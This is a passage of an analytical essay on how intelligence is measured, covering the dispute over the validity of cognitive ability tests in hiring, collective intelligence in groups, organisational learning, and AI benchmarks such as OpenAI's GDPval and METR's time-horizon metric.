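The defence is weaker for claims about abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems possess "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". Because this claim is about what produces the answers, they need evidence that the tasks draw on the same abilities in models as in people. Burnell and colleagues need such evidence too, because they want tasks that isolate each faculty. A task that isolates memory in people may test something else in a model that still has the material in its prompt. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their profiles.

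High scores depend more than low ones on evidence about how scores on different tasks go together. Failure on many different memory tasks is direct evidence of a gap. Full marks for mathematics show that GPT-5 could do the tasks its graders chose, but concluding that it could do many others requires further evidence. Psychologists have that evidence for people, because they have studied how human scores go together. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by asking graders to rephrase questions and by treating success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. A grader who follows this advice will have better grounds for the marks in each row of the table, though not for adding the rows together.

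## What organisational research means by intelligence

Psychologists compiled their lists of abilities to describe how people's minds differ. Employers and the researchers who advise them want to know whether a test score predicts how well someone will do a job, why some teams solve problems better than others, and how a whole organisation comes to know things or fails to. Organisational researchers use the word "intelligence" when discussing all three questions, and each use would lead to a different test of an AI system.

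### Does ability predict performance at work?

The best-known estimate of how well intelligence predicts job performance is a correlation of 0.51, reported by Schmidt and Hunter (1998) in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. They summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees, from intelligence tests to handwriting analysis, and concluded that general mental ability, their name for g, was the best predictor for applicants with no experience of the job. The 0.51 comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that Hunter had done for the US Department of Labor. It covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery, which includes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning.

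Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability test scores and job performance to 0.31. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same prepared questions, was higher, at 0.42.

The difference between a validity of 0.51 and one of 0.31 matters to an employer. Suppose a firm fills skilled jobs with the top half of its applicants on an ability test. If scores follow a normal distribution, its hires will score 0.80 standard deviations above the average applicant. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output in skilled work at 32% of the average. With a validity of 0.51, the firm should get 0.51 × 0.80 × 32%, or about 13%, more output than if it had hired at random, compared with about 8% more with a validity of 0.31.

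Part of the gap comes from comparing different jobs. Kulikowski (2023) points out in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that the 0.51 is for jobs of medium complexity, while the 0.31 is for jobs of all kinds. Schmidt and Hunter's figures run from 0.23 for completely unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) report in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* that Hunter's average across all levels of complexity was 0.45. The gap for jobs of all kinds is therefore about 0.14. Most of the argument since 2021 has been about a single statistical correction.

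### The applicants nobody hired

An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, they will all have fairly similar scores, and the test will seem to matter less than it would among all applicants. This is range restriction. Hunter, Schmidt and Le, in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the standard correction for an employer who selected directly on the test:

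ρ = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among employees, and ρ is the estimated correlation among all applicants. U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, then ρ is 0.375 / √(1 + 1.25 × 0.0625), or about 0.36.

These are the values from Hunter's meta-analysis. Before applying the formula, the usual procedure also corrects for errors in measuring job performance, which raises 0.25 to 0.32. The formula then gives 0.46, very close to Hunter's published average.

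Both sides accept the formula but disagree about U, because Hunter had no scores from applicants. Hunter instead pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores as the spread for applicants to any one job. Employees within a single job had 67% of that spread, which makes U 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5.

Sackett and colleagues argue that a ratio this high is implausible. In about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to people who already had the job, and in the rest they did not show the scores to the employer. Since nobody was hired based on this test, employees' scores would vary less than applicants' only if employers had selected on something related to it, such as an interview, and that effect is small. If an employer hires the top 30% on a method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, employees' scores still have about 91% of the applicants' spread. To reduce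 the spread to 67%, employers would have to hire roughly the top 30% on another test that correlated at 0.9 with this one. The highest correlations they could find between different selection methods were around 0.5.

They concluded that researchers who do not know how much the range has narrowed should not correct for it. Their 0.31 is a weighted average from four sets of studies, corrected only for errors in measuring performance.

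Their opponents reply that making no correction is also a guess. Kulikowski argues that employers select for ability even without a test, since they consider education and interview applicants, and people tend to move towards jobs that suit their abilities. This is plausible, but only some of this selection affects U. If people sort themselves before they apply, scores vary less among applicants as well as among employees.

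Salgado and Moscoso offer better support for Hunter. They cite a 1994 study, which Sackett co-wrote, showing that the scores of applicants for most jobs were only about 10% less varied than those of the whole population. Hunter's stand-in for the applicants was therefore not far off. But they also cite a later analysis of the same test battery, in which employees had about 88% of the full spread instead of 67%. Sackett and colleagues report 94% for a further 264 studies that followed the same procedure. The choice among these figures makes a large difference to the result. Each row below starts from an observed correlation of 0.25 and makes the same correction for errors in measuring performance:

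| Employees' spread as a share of applicants' | U | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (Hunter) | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 74% (Hunter, if applicants vary 10% less than the workforce) | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 88% (later analysis of the same battery) | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| 94% (264 later studies) | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 100% (no correction) | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Hunter and colleagues think the true figure is higher than any of these. When employers select on something other than the test, they narrow the range of real ability, but random errors in the test scores make the narrowing look smaller than it is. The standard formula then corrects too little, and Hunter and colleagues estimate that earlier work had understated the validity of ability tests by about 25%. Their method still needs a value for U, so an estimate that uses the wrong value will still be wrong.

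Sackett and colleagues' ranking of selection methods is less well supported. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that Sackett and colleagues correct some methods for range restriction but not others, so a method may rank higher only because it was corrected. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to earlier critics, says that Sackett and colleagues favour a correction whenever the necessary information is available, but that studies often don't report how the employer originally chose its staff. The dispute is ongoing, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* in September 2025.

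I think the average for the old data is most likely in the mid-0.30s, because Hunter's 67% is the outlier among the three measured spreads.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found even lower correlations, 0.16 observed and 0.22 corrected.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, suggest that education explains the fall. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods. In the extreme comparison, ability explained 42.3% of the variation in performance in the historical data and 2.6% in the contemporary data. In their account, employers now use degrees as a rough substitute for an ability test, so the applicants for a given job have become more alike in ability before anyone tests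 them. Ability could matter as much as ever to the work itself, even though a test of it is less useful for choosing between applicants.

The same thing can happen when a firm chooses an AI model. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at 0.50 with usefulness across all language models, but the firm shortlists only the leading ones, whose scores vary 40% as much. The expected correlation within the shortlist is about 0.23. The benchmark would then be little help in choosing among the shortlisted models, but it would still be a good way to draw up the shortlist. The firm might miss this and conclude that the benchmark is nearly worthless.

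Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, observe that the best predictors tend to be specific to a job, such as tests of job knowledge (0.40) or samples of the work (0.33), while general traits tend to do worse. If this carries over to AI, a law firm would learn more from giving a model some of its own cases than from a general intelligence index. However, the comparison has the weakness that Bobko and colleagues identified, and 0.33 is hardly different from the 0.31 for general cognitive ability tests. One general test can also serve for hundreds of jobs, an advantage that the correlations don't measure.

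### What counts as good performance?

All these correlations depend on a measure of job performance, which is no easier to observe than intelligence. Personnel psychologists call this the criterion problem. Most studies use a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree. One widely used meta-analysis found that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers typically correlate at about 0.52. Sackett and colleagues prefer 0.60, and Salgado and Moscoso found 0.70 in studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, where government analysts had helped the supervisors with their ratings.

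To correct for this disagreement, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the agreement between raters, so the less the raters agree, the more the correction raises the test's apparent validity. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.30 when agreement is 0.70, 0.32 when it is 0.60, and 0.35 when it is 0.52.

This correction is reasonable if supervisors make independent, random mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes they share. If every supervisor in a company overrates people who talk confidently in meetings, their ratings will agree closely, the correction will be small, and a test of confident talking will look like an excellent predictor of performance.

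The correlation varies with the measure of performance. For jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso estimate that general ability correlates at 0.57 with work samples (set tasks that employees carry out), 0.46 with supervisors' ratings and 0.39 with production records. These figures also correct for errors in the ability test. For jobs of low complexity, the estimates are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.21. One possible explanation is that work samples show what people can do when they try their hardest, while production records show what they usually do.

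Production records also have errors. In jobs without piece rates, the reliability of output figures was 0.55 for a single week, 0.83 for four weeks and 0.97 for thirty. A week's output is about as unreliable as one supervisor's opinion. Even thirty weeks of output would not show whether a worker helped colleagues or left them with mistakes to fix.

The estimate of 13% more output now looks less reliable, because it uses a correlation based mostly on supervisors' ratings to predict output. If production records are a better guide to output than ratings, the gain would be smaller.

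A company that wants to validate an AI benchmark against real work also has to choose how to measure that work. It could ask managers to rate the model's output, count the tasks the model completes, or check months later how many of those tasks someone had to redo. A benchmark could predict one of these measures well and another badly. Most benchmarks also resemble a work sample more than a production record, because developers usually report what a model can do under favourable conditions.

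### Can a group be intelligent?

A hiring test treats ability as something each person brings to work. A team led by the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley asked whether groups have a general ability of their own. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), they applied Spearman's method to groups instead of individuals. If groups that do well on one task also do well on others, factor analysis should find a general factor, which the team called c.

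In their first study, the researchers tested each person's intelligence and randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three. Each group spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

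One factor, c, explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as g explains in individual tests. The next factor explained 18% and 20%. With a method that sets aside the variation specific to each task, c explained 31% and 35%.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the first study, c correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles, 0.80 with a group typing task and 0.66 with planning the shopping trip, but only 0.42 with moral judgements and 0.38 with brainstorming. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in scores that c accounted for, which was 74% for the puzzles and 14% for brainstorming. A manager would have learned little from a team's c score about how well it could come up with ideas.

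The score did predict success at the final task, draughts, which the researchers had left out of the factor analysis. The correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence. Across both studies, c itself was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the highest scorer (0.19). It was more strongly correlated with social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores (−0.41, among the groups that wore recording badges). Groups with more women had higher ones (0.23), largely because women did better on the test of social sensitivity.

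The weak link with members' ability attracted the most attention, but the study may understate it. With 192 groups, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.29. Random assignment also restricts the range of group averages. The average ability of three randomly chosen people varies only 58% as much as the ability of individuals, because high and low scorers tend to cancel out. If group averages varied as much as individuals do, the range restriction formula would give a correlation of about 0.25. The variation between groups in real companies lies somewhere between these two cases, since companies often put their strongest people together.

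Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* takes a middle position, citing their work as evidence that individual intelligence may be one of several causes of collective intelligence.

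Other critics doubt that there is a general factor at all. Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined the evidence in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and judged it insufficient. Some of the correlations in the first study may explain why. Brainstorming correlated weakly with c, the mean correlation between tasks was only 0.28, and some pairs of tasks, such as brainstorming and moral judgement (0.12), were close to unrelated. A common factor could also arise because some groups tried harder at everything. Woolley and colleagues found that motivation did not predict c, which counts against this explanation, although self-reports of motivation are not always accurate.

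Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and in 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others added a much larger analysis of 22 studies. They concluded that the factor was robust, and that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) complicate this result in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. Using data from 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, they found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. This resembles the layered structure that psychologists find in individuals, and it would explain why one score predicts some group tasks much better than others.

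The factor may also depend on the setting. Groups have tended to show it on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones. Barlow argues in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that group performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent they are. Because AI agents usually work together by exchanging text, results from virtual groups probably apply better to them than results from groups that meet in person.

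If collective intelligence is partly separate from members' ability, a model's benchmark scores will not be enough to predict how a team of its copies will perform. To test this directly, researchers could follow Woolley's design by giving many teams of agents several unrelated tasks and checking whether the same teams kept doing well. They would also need to run single agents with the same total computing budget, because a team of ten may do better simply by having ten attempts.

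Human groups differ because their members differ, but a developer can fill every team with copies of one model, so the design needs an important change. Differences between these teams would come from how the developer divided the work and let the agents communicate, so a "collective intelligence" score would describe that arrangement more than the model. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, in which case an agent that checks another's work will often miss the same errors.

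In teams that combine people with AI, the same assistant may help one colleague and distract another. The psychologist Alexander Haslam and colleagues have proposed the term "socially minded intelligence" for both how well individuals work flexibly with others and how well a group draws on its members. Under this definition, an assistant's score would have to reflect its effect on the people around it as well as the quality of its answers.

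### How organisations come to know things

A company can employ clever people in effective teams and still fail to learn what it needs to know. The sociologist Harold Wilensky studied such failures in *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), using "intelligence" to mean gathering, processing, interpreting and communicating the information that decision-makers need. Hierarchy can hinder this, for example when each level of management softens bad news before passing it up. The management scholar Mary Ann Glynn later drew a closer parallel with individual intelligence, describing an organisation's intelligence as its capacity to process information in ways that help it adapt.

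In 1991, the organisational theorist James March used a simple model to show how an organisation can learn too quickly. The organisation in the model has a code, which is its set of accepted beliefs. Over time, new members adopt the code, and the code takes in the beliefs of members whose views are more accurate. If new members adopt the code very fast, their different beliefs disappear before the organisation can learn from them. Everyone soon agrees, but they end up knowing less than if the newcomers had conformed more slowly.

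On this view, researchers can learn little about whether an AI system makes a company more intelligent by testing the system on its own. An assistant might answer every question correctly according to the company handbook and still speed up the conformity that March warned about. To find out, researchers would have to study the company's decisions before and after it adopted the assistant, including whether staff still reported errors in the handbook.

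In *What counts as intelligence?*, Lee (2025), who teaches at ESCP Business School, argues that AI systems favour knowledge that people can quantify and predict over knowledge that depends on intuition, relationships or context. As companies rely on these systems, they come to treat whatever the systems can process as the only real intelligence.

Lee writes that the language-learning app Duolingo, one of her examples, rewards fast recall, standard pronunciation and correct multiple-choice answers, but cannot assess improvisation, conversational nuance or switching between languages. A learner may therefore do well in the app and struggle in a real conversation. In the terms used for benchmarks, this is construct underrepresentation. Lee adds that the scores change learners' idea of what it means to know a language.

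Another of Lee's examples is hiring software that assesses candidates' emotional intelligence from their tone, fluency and rate of speech. Lee thinks emotional intelligence consists more of responding to other people and coping with ambiguity. A hypothetical candidate with a stammer could be excellent at calming angry customers and still get a low score. Lee argues that a company that relies on such software for years may come to define good communication as fluent speech.

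The argument is plausible, but the paper is a discussion draft that has not been peer reviewed and has no data of its own. For Duolingo, Lee cites a company blog post and does not compare learners' results in the app with their ability to hold a conversation. The hiring example draws on an article about the ethics of AI in recruitment and gives no figures on whether the software's scores predict performance, or whether companies changed their idea of good communication after they began using it. The examples also describe products as they were at particular times. Software that once recorded only right and wrong answers may now hold a conversation, which could change what it can assess.

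Hiring research gives a reason to doubt that informal judgement is always the better alternative. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of unstructured interviews, which rely most on the interviewer's intuition, at 0.19, compared with 0.42 for structured ones. Standard questions seem to remove more noise than insight. Lee could reply that both figures depend on supervisors' ratings, and that supervisors may overlook the same relational skills as the software does. The criterion problem makes that objection hard to dismiss.

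A company could test part of Lee's argument by letting the software score a group of applicants, hiring some of them regardless of their scores, and asking their customers and colleagues a year later how good they are with people. If low scorers were as good as high scorers, the software would be measuring something other than the skill the company wanted. Showing that the software had also changed the company's idea of that skill would take longer, because someone would have to record what managers valued before it was introduced.

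## Measuring AI by human work

A firm can test welders by asking them to join two pipes and inspecting the result, without needing a theory of intelligence. Two well-known measures of AI apply this idea to office work and programming. OpenAI's GDPval compares models' reports, spreadsheets and slides with those of experienced professionals. The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people.

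### Choosing the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the US economy rather than a list of abilities. It takes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selects the computer-based occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks. GPT-4o labelled every task listed in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each job. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

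Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In an invented example, a property manager receives a year of repair invoices and has to produce next year's budget and a letter to the tenants. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Half of the published tasks take an expert five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

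### Is the model's version better?

To grade the work on a task, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model did each of the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to the human professional's.

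Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. The win rates of OpenAI's own models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are now several generations old. A score of 50% would mean that graders liked a model's finished products about as well as an expert's, not that the model could do half of the expert's job.

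The Elo ratings that Artificial Analysis uses for office work compare models with one another rather than with a professional. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The difference in ratings doesn't measure whether either model's work would satisfy a client.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time GPT-5 could save. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and the model was 90 times faster, at about 4.5 minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to check its work, and in the 61% of cases where the model didn't win, the estimate assumes that the expert then does the whole task. The expected time is

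4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

so the 90-fold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12. With GPT-4o, using the model would have made the work slower.

The assumption about redoing work is probably too strict. Other experts re-examined the outputs that had lost and rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Their most common verdict was "acceptable, but worse than the professional's". If the expert redid only that 29%, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes and the factor would rise to 2.2. A firm's gain therefore depends heavily on whether it needs the better version or just a usable one.

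### How far graders agree

Open-ended work has no answer key, so GDPval scores are only as reliable as the graders. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade in their place, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

The automated grader looks nearly as good as an expert, but both agreement rates are less impressive once corrected for chance. If there were only two verdicts and both were equally common, random grading would produce 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, would then be 0.42 for the experts and 0.32 for the automated grader. The real values depend on how often each verdict occurred and on ties. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.67 on a related statistic, even for exploratory tests. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement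 statistic. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so that share is not an estimate for the whole field.

Averaging over 220 tasks reduces the effect of random disagreement between graders, but not the effect of tastes they share. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 did noticeably better with a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting, combined with picking the best of several attempts. The prompt alone raised its score by five percentage points. This is a real improvement for a client presentation, but mostly irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether a tax calculation is right.

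The graders may also have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A language model used as an automated grader can also favour its own writing. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human graders and don't regard their automated one as a full substitute.

Even a perfectly consistent scorer can be wrong. Caban cites an airline-booking test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, and every grader applying the same rules would have agreed on that result.

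### Questions, colleagues and mistakes

A GDPval request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one chance to respond. Real clients often leave out something important, and a good accountant would ask them for it. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to measure part of this problem by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, but it still could not ask questions, so the experiment tested how well it guessed what the client wanted.

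Some other benchmarks allow conversation, usually with a second language model playing the customer. This adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to the agent's ability. In a study that Caban describes, an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

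GDPval also excludes work that depends on communication between people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. It therefore doesn't test whether a model can remember a colleague's earlier objection or explain to a client why last month's figures were wrong.

Responsibility for errors is harder to score. A win rate would hardly distinguish a model that is slightly worse on 2% of tasks from one that is disastrous on them. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or a little under 2% of all its outputs, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If a firm used the outputs unchecked and each catastrophic mistake cost $20,000, the expected loss would be around $360 per task, about the same as paying the expert to do it ($361). Human professionals make terrible mistakes too, but GDPval did not measure how often.

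### A score in minutes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which needs no expert graders because a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and measured how much less often the models succeeded on tasks that took people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is one half.

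The prediction comes from a logistic curve. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, then the probability of success p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Every doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side, the log-odds of success, by β. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side has to be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than 60 minutes. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. The rest of the curve looks like this:

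| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

These numbers are realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of 0.56. In the example above, the horizon at 99% reliability would be about 18 seconds, so the one-hour figure isn't informative for someone who needs that reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

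METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone, and that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

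In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates since then have risen quickly. Those for the four models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
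| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

### Running out of long tasks

The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it had few that were hard enough for the model to fail. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate. The task suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

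METR had already enlarged the suite once, in January 2026, to 228 tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A month later, METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated too. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. METR (2026) cited this as an example of how results depend more on the analyst's choices as the suite becomes saturated. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

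In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

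### Is human time a scale of difficulty for a machine?

A task can take a person a long time because it involves work that a computer does quickly, such as typing or looking things up. METR avoids the most obvious cases. For example, it does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. But whether the remaining differences in human time match differences in difficulty for a model is an empirical question.

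Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time, t, makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), and let the data determine its shape. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks can therefore nearly do thirty-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase and covers the same distance on METR's chart, but it requires a much larger improvement. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

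Human time therefore predicts difficulty well across these software tasks overall, but poorly within that region. It does worse on other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little correlation with AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, much as Epoch AI does for its index. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from the better-fitting curve were. METR's chart may therefore reflect ability at software tasks well even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. This supports the claim that models have improved steadily, but not the claim that a particular model can do an afternoon's work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*,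 disputes the first claim as well. Calling progress exponential requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

The human times are uncertain. METR usually has about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every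 version of the analysis.

If every human time were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

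### Another mix of tasks

METR changed its task suite in January, which gives some idea of how stable the trend is. METR reports that the doubling time for the whole period from 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days with either suite. For models since 2023, the new tasks lowered the estimate from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two estimates are compatible, since the new one is within the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days, but they give very different results when extrapolated several years ahead.

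Both suites consist mainly of programming and related tasks, which AI companies have worked especially hard to improve at. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year and notes that the acceleration may partly reflect this focus. Tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to use in training, because developers can reward success automatically. Improvement on such tasks may not carry over to choosing a research question or calming an angry customer.

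METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose horizons for some kind of office work are 100 times shorter than for programming but grow at the same rate. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, office work would be about 2.4 years behind. If its horizons grow more slowly, the gap will widen. The trend itself may not continue at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian say that tasks longer than those in the current suite, which go up to about 30 hours, might be unusually easy or hard for models relative to their length.

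### What happened when developers used the tools

In 2025, METR also tested AI outside its benchmark, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports the 19% slowdown.

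This is consistent with the time horizons measured then, because METR's human times come mostly from people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to a code base took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in it than its regular maintainers did. If a maintainer is ten times faster, a task at a model's one-hour horizon would take that maintainer six minutes. Writing the instructions and checking the model's result could easily take longer.

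The trial used tools from early 2025, and a follow-up had trouble measuring the effect of newer ones. The February 2026 estimates were that AI saved developers from the original trial 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers were now unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the study will find no saving.

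OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. Citing OpenAI's paper, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with projections based on METR's chart. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. The ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap because it compares the best model anywhere with the models OpenAI was using. For matching models,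 the ratio is 33. Others, not METR, derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index, and METR considers even its own direct measurements unreliable in that range.

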